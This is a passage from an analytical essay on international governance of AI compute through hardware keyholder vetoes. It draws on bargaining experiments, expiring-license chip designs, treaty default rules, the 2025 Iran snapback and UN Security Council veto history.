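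Aarne and Petrie describe an extreme version, in which chips stop working unless the keyholders regularly sign new firmware. A state that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign firmware for anyone else's. Its data centers would keep running while its rivals' shut down.

### Many runs, and a fee from every keyholder

When the parties know what a run is worth, a keyholder has a reason to settle, because it gets nothing if it asks for too much. The outcome is worse when keyholders set standing charges without knowing the value of each run. The legal scholar Michael Heller described the general problem in 1998, in an article about Russia's disappointing attempts to move from socialist to market institutions. In what he called the "tragedy of the anticommons", a resource goes to waste because many people each have the right to keep the others out. The name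 reverses the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overgraze a shared pasture because none of them may exclude the others.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modeled this in *Symmetric Tragedies*. Their example is a parking lot beside a village. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. When the seller of green permits raises her price, both sellers lose customers, but she considers only her own loss. Both therefore charge too much, and the lot stands partly empty.

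Suppose operators propose 100 runs a year, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each of n keyholders sets the fee for its consent that brings it the most revenue. Each will charge 100/(n+1). A single keyholder charges 50, and half the runs go ahead. Four keyholders charge 20 each, or 80 in total, and only 20 runs go ahead. With nine keyholders, only 10 runs go ahead. The four keyholders also collect less revenue this way, 1,600 in total instead of the 2,500 they would have collected if they had agreed on a combined fee of 50.

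Whether operators should fear cooperation among keyholders depends on the threshold. Cooperation raises the price when keyholders could replace one another, but lowers it when each has a veto, because they no longer add separate fees on top of each other's.

Buchanan and Yoon's result is theoretical and assumes that the excluders don't trust each other enough to strike a deal. A handful of governments that meet regularly might agree on a joint fee. But keyholders could also demand things other than money, such as another month of review or another look at the operator's trade secrets. These demands add up just as fees do, and they are harder to cap because any one of them may be reasonable.

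### Unanimity and majority rule in the laboratory

In theory, bargainers who understand each other's position agree immediately under any voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected real people to do worse under unanimity. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested this with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three proposed and voted on ways to divide £20. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity.

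In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. But the money was shared much more evenly under unanimity, where almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%. Under majority rule, students gradually learned to leave someone out, and in the last ten of the fifteen games, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing.

Seventeen more failures per hundred proposals, each costing a tenth of the money, add up to less than 2% of the total. A delayed training run could cost its operator far more or far less than that.

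Under unanimity, students also rejected more of the offers that, according to the theory, were just barely worth accepting (64%, compared with 48% under majority rule). Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that someone who refuses an offer under majority rule may get nothing from the next one, but under unanimity the next proposer has to offer them something. This fits the result about spare keyholders.

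This second finding is shaky. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, ran a similar experiment with groups of three and seven, in which each rejected proposal halved the money. Proposals again failed more often under unanimity. In groups of three, 74% of first proposals passed under unanimity and 88% under majority rule, and in groups of seven the figures were 67% and 75%. But after allowing for what people were offered, Miller and Vanberg found no general tendency to refuse more often under unanimity. In the larger groups, people with a veto were more willing to accept a low offer. Much of the extra delay seems to have arisen because more people had to say yes.

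These students all had the same amount to lose. Miller and colleagues tested their own model in an experiment that comes closer to a rival keyholder's position. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, and each failed proposal had a one-in-three chance of ending the talks. If the talks ended, each member received a fixed fallback amount.

| Fallbacks of the three members | First proposals passed, majority rule | First proposals passed, unanimity |
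|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% |

If groups with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 kept passing proposals at the same rates in later rounds, about 91% would eventually agree under majority rule, but only 56% under unanimity. As the model predicts, members with a veto gained a lot from a good fallback. Under unanimity, proposers offered a member with a fallback of 60 about 31 tokens more than a member with a fallback of zero. Under majority rule, they offered members with the higher fallback no more, and left them out more often.

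Some refusals were poor strategy. A member with a fallback of zero who was the only one to block a proposal lost a good deal on average by doing so. When all three fallbacks were 20, an equal split passed 85% of the time under unanimity, but a split of 36, 32 and 32 passed only 57%. People turned down money over a difference of four tokens, which suggests that governments might also refuse terms they consider insulting.

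Secrecy gives a keyholder another reason to refuse. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) reports an experiment in which only the members themselves knew how much they stood to lose if the talks failed. In a design in the AEA RCT Registry that matches this experiment, a member who would get 10 points if the talks failed is offered exactly 10. She should accept under majority rule, since the proposer can turn to somebody else, but refuse under unanimity, because refusing makes it look as if she would get 45 without a deal and may bring a better offer. Piazolo and Vanberg found this kind of signaling under unanimity, and groups reached agreement less often than under majority rule.

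Agranov and Tergiman (2025), in *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity*, studied groups whose members could talk before voting. According to Miller and colleagues, who cite a 2016 version of the work, talking eliminated costly delay under unanimity and made the shares more equal. Keyholders would certainly talk, so the table probably overstates how often keyholders who want a deal would fail to reach one. The table is weak evidence about a keyholder that doesn't want a deal, since every student in these experiments was there to earn money.

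### Four reasons for refusing

A keyholder may refuse consent because it sincerely thinks the run is dangerous. It may also want payment, a delay to the run, or leverage in an unrelated dispute, which members of the EU and NATO have sought with their vetoes. These motives look alike from the outside because a keyholder can claim to be worried about safety whatever its real reason. The operator needs to know the real reason, since a redesign will satisfy a keyholder with a sincere objection but not a rival that wants to delay the run.

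| Motive | What would end the refusal | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | A safer run, or convincing test results | The keyholder names a specific danger and applies the same standard to its own runs and its allies' |
| Payment | Money, technology or access, with the run unchanged | The price follows the value of the run, not its danger |
| Unrelated dispute | A concession on, say, trade or sanctions | Refusals begin and end with the dispute and affect harmless runs too |
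| Delay for advantage | Nothing the operator can afford | Each answered objection gives way to a new one, and the refusals fall on whoever is ahead |

These tests follow from the motives, and nobody has tried them on real keyholders. The most useful is probably to fix the stated danger, change nothing else, and see whether the keyholder signs. Even that can mislead, because an honest keyholder may find a second problem after the operator fixes the first. A keyholder that wants technology can also call its demand a safety measure, for instance by insisting on a copy of the model for inspection. Asking for payment doesn't prove bad faith, because a country that the run puts at risk could fairly ask for compensation.

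A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a keyholder objects to a run, especially under unanimity, where even a keyholder with no objection has a reason to refuse at first. Patterns appear only over many requests, and a scheme that covers a few enormous runs a year would take a long time to produce them. Keyholders could speed this up by giving written reasons for every refusal and stating in advance what would change their minds. A keyholder could still lie, but it would have to keep its reasons consistent from one run to the next.

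### What the veto protects

The example of the run worth 100 left out everyone the run might harm, which matters for Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that AI development should perhaps need the consent of all major stakeholders. Suppose the run would do 30 worth of damage to one keyholder's country. If four of five signatures are enough, the operator gets them from the other four, and the country bears the loss. If all five must sign, the operator has to pay that country at least 30, so part of what looked like extortion is compensation. If the damage is 150, the run destroys more than it creates, and of the two rules only unanimity stops it.

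Miller and colleagues prove a similar result in their model. Under unanimity, members agree only to deals worth at least as much as their fallbacks combined. Under any weaker rule, they can agree to deals that leave the group worse off. In some cases even the members who vote yes would have been better off with no deal, presumably because they fear that the next proposal will leave them out. Similarly, a government might approve a run it considers reckless if it expects the others to go ahead without it.

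Fear of being left out can also make a group hurry. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of three could divide $24 immediately or wait. Waiting carried a 20% risk of losing everything, but if the game continued, the sum had an even chance of growing to $96. Groups put off dividing the $24 96% of the time and earned $56.25 on average under unanimity, compared with 76% and $47.13 under majority rule. Agranov, quoted in Caltech's *Decision by Committee*, explains that members under majority rule often rush to approve small budgets because they might not be part of a later deal. When the sum could only grow to $48, or not at all, the two rules did about equally well. Unanimity therefore has an advantage when waiting can bring a large gain. That could be true of a dangerous model if another year of safety research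 would make it much safer, though AI developers rarely agree on how much a year would help.

Vetoes also protect members from one another. Aarne and Petrie note that a majority might not only slow a state's chips but also force a leading AI state to share its technology. They add that some people would welcome such pressure as a check on concentrated power, and that states might accept it if they didn't know which of them would end up in the lead. A veto held by another state can serve the same purpose, since a state that can hold up the whole system can insist on a fairer share of the benefits or on more safety. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that unanimity can also make members more candid when their votes could harm them personally, because majority rule tempts each of them to leave the unpopular vote to someone else. A small country that is afraid to offend a powerful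 ally might be in that position.

The results on holdouts weaken this case. A veto guarantees its holder a minimum, but the largest gains go to whoever has the best fallback. In Miller and colleagues' model, with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, the strongest member gets 73 of the 100 tokens under unanimity and the other two get 13 each. Among keyholders, the strongest member would be a state with plenty of chips outside the scheme, which is unlikely to be the party that most needs protection. Under majority rule, the two weaker members do better in the model, getting 38 each against the strongest member's 25, although the strong member's disadvantage was smaller and less consistent in the experiment.

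Second, a keyholder can sell its consent. Suppose a run would earn its operator 1,000 and do 2,000 worth of damage around the world, of which only 300 falls on the countries that hold keys. The operator can fully compensate those countries and still keep 700. Every major stakeholder has then agreed to the run, but everyone else suffers 1,700 worth of damage. The argument from consent therefore requires a veto that its holder can't sell, and keyholders who answer to the people at risk.

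Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a similar arrangement for military uses of AI research. Their vetoes would apply only when a use crossed thresholds set in advance, such as credible military integration, and the other side could appeal. They want communities exposed to the harm to hold some of the vetoes, and they admit that hostile actors might capture the process. Such limits would make it harder for a keyholder to demand something in return for consent or to punish an operator over an unrelated quarrel, but would also shift some power to whoever hears the appeals. If that body can overrule a keyholder, the keyholder no longer really has a veto.

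On balance, the evidence supports giving vetoes over a narrow class of very dangerous runs and using spare keyholders for everything else. People seem to choose roughly this way when they can. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* that groups preferred less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and other people's choices could do them little harm. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar division, with the veto covering chips used for research and development but not those that run existing models, particularly in critical systems. None of this would change the behavior of a rival that wants the new model delayed, since it can keep refusing for plausible reasons without asking for anything in return.

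## What should happen to the computers when the keyholders cannot agree?

A keyholder that refuses everything can force the default, which is what the chips do when there is no agreement. If the default is to stop, the keyholder can shut the chips down, but if it is to keep running under the old rules, the keyholder can only block changes. Designers have to choose the default in advance, because the chips must either compute or sit idle even when the keyholders haven't agreed. The evidence comes from published designs, simple models, and the defaults that governments have written into agreements on weapons, trade and oil.

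### Counting the keyholders who say nothing

Suppose five keyholders control a data center. A signing rule might let a run start once four of them have signed, while an objection rule might let it start after a week unless two have objected. If all five always vote, both rules allow the same runs, because four yes votes mean at most one no. The rules differ when a keyholder stays silent, because silence counts as refusal under the signing rule and as consent under the objection rule.

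Suppose also that each keyholder has a 20% chance of not answering in time, independently of the others, and that those who do answer always judge correctly. Under the signing rule, no misuse gets through, but 26% of legitimate requests fail because two or more keyholders don't answer in time. Under the objection rule, every legitimate request goes ahead, but so do 0.7% of attempted misuses.

That trade looks good only if the keyholders' silences are accidental. An operator planning a misuse could submit its request during a holiday or bury it among hundreds of harmless ones, and an attacker could cut the keyholders' communications. If all five keyholders fall silent, the signing rule blocks every run, whereas the objection rule allows every run, including any misuse.

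Even when every keyholder responds, the power of a single keyholder under unanimity depends on the default. One keyholder can halt the chips if running them requires everyone's consent, or protect a misuse if stopping them does. Aarne and Petrie describe operating licenses that any one of several major states could issue, so all of them would have to refuse a license to shut a chip down. They suggest this to prevent abuse of the off-switch, and it would do that well, but a state that wanted to keep a dangerous project going could license it.

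### What a veto protects

A veto lets any keyholder keep the default in place, so requiring unanimity can make a scheme strict or lax, depending on the default. Suppose three keyholders would tolerate training runs of up to 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If every run needs everyone's consent, the largest that can go ahead is 10^24, the most cautious keyholder's limit. If all runs are allowed until everyone agrees to a cap, the lowest cap that all three will accept is 10^26, the most risk-tolerant keyholder's limit. Under majority rule, the limit is 10^25 with either default.

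The default also affects how much one party pays the other for an agreement, and even which party pays, because it determines what each gets if talks fail. Suppose a state that leads in AI and a state that lags behind are negotiating a new restriction that would leave the leader 10 worse off and the laggard 30 better off. They split the gains from agreeing equally, as in the bargaining models described earlier. If the old rules continue when talks fail, the laggard has to pay the leader 20 to accept the restriction. If all chips lock instead, leaving the leader 100 worse off and the laggard 20 worse off, the leader accepts the restriction and also pays the laggard 20.

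### Why an off-switch has to be an expiring license

The owner of a data center controls what reaches its chips and can therefore block a regulator's stop signal. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats an expiring license as the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops when its license expires unless a new one arrives, so an owner can't keep it running by blocking incoming messages. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a similar reason for this design, which engineers call a dead man's switch: no signal can reliably reach chips in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection.

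Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each one controls an essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or data routing. The circuit has an allowance that falls by one with every operation it authorizes, and it stops working when the allowance reaches zero. To get more, the circuit generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and raises its allowance. The number is different each time, so the owner can't reuse an old license. Ten thousand of these circuits would cover about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Nobody has yet tested the design in silicon.

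The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a chip with weeks of allowance left would lose it all in a power cut and need fresh consent to restart. If the keyholders were deadlocked at that moment, the chip would stay shut down until they agreed. Petrie also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

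The length of the license determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If keyholders decide at a random point during a 90-day license not to renew it, the chips run for another 45 days on average. With a two-day license, the average is one day. A short license stops a dangerous use quickly, but it also lets a keyholder who wants a concession threaten a nearly immediate shutdown. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that frequent renewals burden operators, and suggests one-way data links that would carry licenses into a secure site without letting any information out.

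A license can also run out after a set amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that unlocks a fixed number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or slows. An owner who expects a dispute can then leave some chips idle and save their allowance for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions this risk and proposes usage reports as a possible fix.

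### Rules that expire after three months

Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to the rules that chips enforce. In their basic design, each update needs every approver's signature and has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. The device uses its own clock to check the date, and it locks if the owner hasn't installed a newer version by the time the old one expires.

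Expiry is meant to make owners install new rules. The alternative is to ask owners to prove which version they are running and punish those who fall behind. But an owner might install an update, prove it, and then secretly return to the old version. Even if the chips prevent that, a state could delay installing an update until everyone else had done so, and for a while only its chips would be free of the new rule.

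Forced expiry creates a worse problem, because every device locks if the approvers can't agree on the next update. Any approver can therefore demand excessive concessions for its signature, and the one that would suffer least from a lockdown will demand the most. In the extreme case described earlier, an approver that had secretly freed its own chips would not suffer at all.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version, so that no single approver can coerce the others by refusing to sign. But approvers can also use extensions to cheat. Suppose one signature is enough to extend, and all the approvers sign a stricter update because of new evidence about a danger. One of them can also secretly sign an extension of the old version and install it in some of its data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version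 exists.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old rules secretly but easier to lock the chips. If any e of n approvers can grant an extension, it takes e to extend the old rules secretly and n−e+1 to lock the chips by refusing. The two numbers add up to n+1. With three approvers and a majority rule, both numbers are two, so two approvers can threaten the third with a lockdown unless it meets their demands.

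Aarne and Petrie also suggest ways to detect or prevent secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they are running, but a state could hide some of its chips in a secret data center and claim they were lost in transit. Or each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so it could not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this second method to further research.

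Extensions also restore the advantage of the most risk-tolerant approver. As long as a majority prefers the old rules to a lockdown, it will extend them every three months, and one approver can block a new restriction for years. A majority that wants stricter rules can threaten to let the old ones lapse, but the threat is credible only if its members would accept a lock on their own chips too.

### Making a failure to agree less costly

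Aarne and Petrie's other proposals change what happens after expiry, or limit what can expire. With a baseline ruleset, a chip whose rules had run out would fall back to a restricted mode instead of locking. In that mode, it might run any workload in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, as well as larger workloads that the authorities had already signed as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights, since no later update could take these uses away.

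A baseline would weaken threats. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose it reduced the leader's loss from failed talks from 100 to 30 and the laggard's from 20 to 10. The leader would no longer pay the laggard, and the laggard would instead pay the leader 10 for the restriction. A separate extension rule might then be unnecessary. States might also accept majority voting on new rules, because a state that disliked the result could fall back to the baseline.

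A baseline is valuable because nobody can force owners to update it, but this also means that a loophole in it would remain in every chip already sold. A model that the authorities had irrevocably approved might turn out years later to be useful for building weapons. The baseline's level is also hard to choose. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a generous baseline would leave little for the scheme to govern, while a very strict one would be almost the same as none. Major states would probably not tolerate a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

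The split mentioned earlier, with a veto over research chips but not deployment chips, would depend on a baseline that kept research off the deployment chips. This works only if the chips can distinguish research from deployment. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning, a common training method, consists of a model producing answers, which is also what a deployed model does for customers. A model that writes software can also do research while running on a deployment chip. The split would therefore need rules about how outputs leave the deployment chips, and those rules would need updating too.

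A ratchet would let rules become more permissive over time but never stricter. The simplest version makes updates optional, so owners install only those that give them more freedom. Nobody then has to fear that a future majority will impose abusive rules. If the scheme starts strict, the most cautious approvers have the advantage, because every relaxation needs the approvers' consent.

The difficulty with a ratchet is that it has to start strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine one being acceptable after a major incident that convinced governments the danger was real but left its extent unclear. New chips might at first run only approved models, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned more. But they could not tighten a rule that proved too loose or force owners to patch a security flaw. Better algorithms could also turn a computation that was harmless when approved into a dangerous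 one.

### A higher bar to start than to continue

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes another way to reduce the damage from disagreement, in which the people an AI agent affects spend a special currency to support or oppose it. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which lets many small contributions outweigh a single larger one. Five supporters who give 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, against 36 for a single opponent who gives 36. The agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue, and the result takes effect through an expiring license for its computing time.

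Suppose the agent needs a margin of 50 to start and 20 to continue. It starts with a margin of 64, then one supporter leaves and the margin falls to 28, which is too low to start a new agent but enough to keep this one running. If another supporter leaves, the margin falls to zero and the license lapses. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small changes of opinion from switching the agent on and off. Chandra and colleagues restrict this rule to agents whose harm is reversible. For agents that could do worse harm, a separately certified safety limit applies regardless of support.

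The same idea suits keyholders because licenses need repeated renewal. A run needs permission to start only once, but a service with monthly licenses needs permission twelve times a year. Suppose again that each of five keyholders misses a deadline 20% of the time, and that nobody can sign late. If renewal takes four signatures, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year is 97%. With three signatures it is 51%, and with two it is 8%. These figures are too high because in practice people would chase up missing signatures, but a rule for renewals still has to be much easier to satisfy than a rule for new runs.

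A sensible default would therefore be to require broad consent for a new frontier run but let existing services continue unless several keyholders refuse to renew them. The drawback is that this favors older systems. Operators have a reason to start early, before the keyholders become more cautious, and a system that the keyholders approved before anyone knew of a danger can keep running with less support than a new one would need to start.

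### Waiting for a restriction to lapse

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues leaves the existing rules in place when the United States and China disagree. But if waiting would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately lower the limits on computation or widen the restrictions on research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can veto the approval, so a country that dislikes a new restriction only has to wait a month. If the change stayed until both countries voted to remove it, the more cautious country would have the advantage, but the head of the technical body could then make lasting rules with the support of only one government.

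A similar choice arises over how a whole agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. If an AI treaty has no clause on ending, international law generally allows the parties to end it only by unanimous consent, so one cautious state can keep the limits in force. If the treaty has a fixed term, the limits lapse unless enough members vote to renew it, so a state that wants to resume the race can wait for the term to end. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to end would use the remaining time to prepare for a restart.

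Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing them. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. This proposal assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. If they could, a right to withdraw would be much less useful, because a state that left the treaty would still need its former partners' signatures to run its machines.

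### Defaults in weapons, trade and oil agreements

Governments have often reversed a default to get around a likely veto. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. The council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

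The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 starts from the opposite default. An inspection needs 30 votes in favor from a council of 51, so 22 members can prevent it by voting no or not voting. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organization set up for the treaty, inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval. They then carry on unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to stop them. To continue beyond 60 days, they need a majority in favor.

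The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses both defaults. Its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* normally requires decisions to pass by consensus, meaning no member present formally objects. But when a country requests a panel to judge its complaint, the members must set one up by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless they decide by consensus not to. The complaining country would have to join that consensus, so in practice nobody can block a panel. The same rule applies to adopting the panel's ruling. Before 1995, under the older trade agreement, the losing country could block a ruling by itself.

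The International Energy Agency was founded in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Under its founding agreement, if the secretariat finds that members as a group have lost, or are likely to lose, at least 7% of their normal oil supply, they must restrain demand and share the remaining oil. These measures take effect automatically unless the governing board decides otherwise by a special majority.

| Decision | Result if too few members vote | Votes that change the result |
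|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Goes ahead | 31 of 41 against |
| Starting a nuclear test inspection | Does not happen | 30 of 51 in favor |
| Continuing it after the progress report | Continues | 26 of 51 against |
| Extending it beyond 60 days | Ends | 26 of 51 in favor |
| Setting up a WTO panel | Goes ahead | Every member present against |
| Emergency oil measures | Take effect | A special majority against |

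These texts are good evidence of what governments will sign, but weaker evidence of how the defaults work under pressure. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. The test ban treaty has never entered into force because not all of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so. Members of the energy agency released emergency oil stocks together five times between 1991 and 2022, each time through a separate decision rather than the automatic trigger. They may have preferred a decision they could control to a formula that bound them in advance.

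The WTO has the longest record with a reversed default, and it shows that removing the veto over one decision can leave members able to block the system through another. Members adopted rulings almost automatically for two decades, but appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and American refusals eventually left the Appellate Body unable to hear cases. An AI scheme could fail in the same way. Even if chips renewed their licenses automatically unless most keyholders objected, a single keyholder might still be able to block the budget or staffing of the office that issues the licenses.

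### The Iran snapback

The clearest test of a reversed default under pressure came in 2025. Ten years earlier, Iran had agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would protect it with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Resolution 2231 therefore contained a provision that became known as the snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. The provision was due to expire on October 18, 2025.

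The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the snapback mechanism, in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members disagreed, the council's president took no action, and most governments did not treat the sanctions as restored.

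France, Germany and Britain were still in the deal when they sent their own notification on August 28, 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and had restricted international inspectors after Israeli and American air strikes in June. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed to new inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency in Cairo on September 9, but the Europeans judged this was not enough.

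On September 19 the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on September 28. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium. The European Union restored its own sanctions the next day.

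Russia and China refused to recognize any of this. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken their own commitments, so the notification had no legal force. On October 18 they joined Iran in telling the United Nations that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with its restrictions. The committee that oversees the UN sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China could also obstruct the sanctions there. In November, after the atomic agency's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, Iran declared the Cairo arrangements over.

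The snapback did what its designers wanted in the Security Council. Russia or China alone could have stopped new sanctions under the ordinary procedure, but under the reversed one they needed nine votes and the consent of Britain, France and the United States, and they found only four votes. But the provision couldn't make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void, and it didn't bring the inspectors back. Its expiry date probably also hurried the Europeans, who had to use their power before October 18.

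A reversed default would be harder to ignore if it were built into chips than if it were only written into a treaty. Sanctions depend on customs officers, banks and shipping companies, and a government can tell its own not to enforce them. A chip stops working when its license expires, even if its owner disputes the legal basis. A state that rejected the outcome would have to break the chips' protections, use hardware outside the scheme or retaliate in some other way. But a mistaken or dishonest trigger would also cause harm before anyone could contest it.

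The failed American attempt of 2020 raises the question of what happens to a party's powers when it leaves, which the chip designers would also have to settle. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign every update, presumably including one that removes a departing state's key. A state could therefore leave the agreement and keep its veto over everyone who stayed, unless the members had agreed on a way to remove keys before they built the first chips.

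## What has the veto done in international organizations that decide by consensus?

Governments have a century-long record of using vetoes in international organizations. None of it concerns computers, and the famous cases are mostly famous because they went badly. Four of them are useful here because they show in detail what a refusal can block, what the blocking member gets for withdrawing it, and what the other members do in the meantime. Studies that compare many organizations better show how much a veto slows decisions in general.

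### The UN Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. An abstention doesn't count as a veto. The veto is narrower than it was in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where any council member could block action. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the UN could not have been founded without the veto, because the major powers would not have joined. When smaller states objected at the founding conference in 1945, an American senator told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, then tore up his copy of the draft.

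By the end of 2025, the permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. These national totals exclude two vetoes cast in private meetings. The Council adopted 2,815 resolutions between 1946 and January 2026, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026), or nearly eleven for every text that a veto stopped. This ratio understates the veto's effect, because members often drop a draft when they expect a permanent member to block it, and dropped drafts don't appear in the voting record.

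Permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoed 30 draft resolutions in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the following ten, about three times as many per year. The seven vetoed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989. The voting rule was the same throughout, so the differences must come from relations among the permanent members and from what each wanted. A chip-control scheme that ran smoothly for its first ten years could therefore still become deadlocked in the next ten.

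Some vetoes kept out new members. The Soviet Union cast 96 vetoes during the Cold War, 37 of them against countries applying to join the UN, when most members sided with the West. It vetoed Japan's admission in 1952 and 1955, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of Security Council vetoes, and Japan joined only at the end of 1956. Keyholders could have the same motive for refusing to admit another keyholder, which matters because adding keyholders is one of the few ways to reduce misuse and obstruction at the same time.

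Members can make large concessions and still fail to win a veto holder's consent, as happened in the UN Security Council in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Iran obstructed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Bahrain drafted a resolution allowing states to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, which in UN language includes military force. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that Bahrain first limited the text to defensive action and then removed the Council's authorization altogether. The final version only encouraged states to coordinate their defensive efforts. Russia and China vetoed it on April 7, with 11 members in favor and two abstaining.

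Russia has argued in the General Assembly that the veto should push Council members toward compromise. In this case, the sponsors compromised so much that the resolution would probably have had no effect on the war, in Lederer and Amiri's judgment. The objection may still have been sincere. According to the UN's record of the debate, China's ambassador told the General Assembly that resolutions must not lend legitimacy to unauthorized military operations, and he may have thought that even the weak text did so. A month earlier, Russia and China had abstained on a resolution that condemned Iran's attacks, and it passed with 13 votes.

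The other veto concerned the Iran sanctions that the snapback restored in 2025 and that remain in force. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China blocked a one-year extension for the experts who monitor them, in a vote of 11 to 2 (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). By August, the same dispute had already kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees that year, a record deadlock of eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The snapback had removed the veto over the sanctions themselves, but Russia and China could still veto the monitors' mandate and withhold consent to the committee posts.

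Appointments are an easy target for vetoes because an organization can't do without them. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto candidates for Secretary-General, and António Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026. In mid-October, none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). By late November there were eight candidates, and Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reported worries about a leadership vacuum. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gives leaked results from November 30. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 favorable votes, two more than she needs, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members.

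Other countries have responded mainly by trying to embarrass the permanent members. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Permanent members don't have to explain their vetoes there, but through 2025 all those that had cast one chose to speak. The debate can't override the veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The high number of vetoes in 2024 suggests that the debates haven't deterred many, although nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

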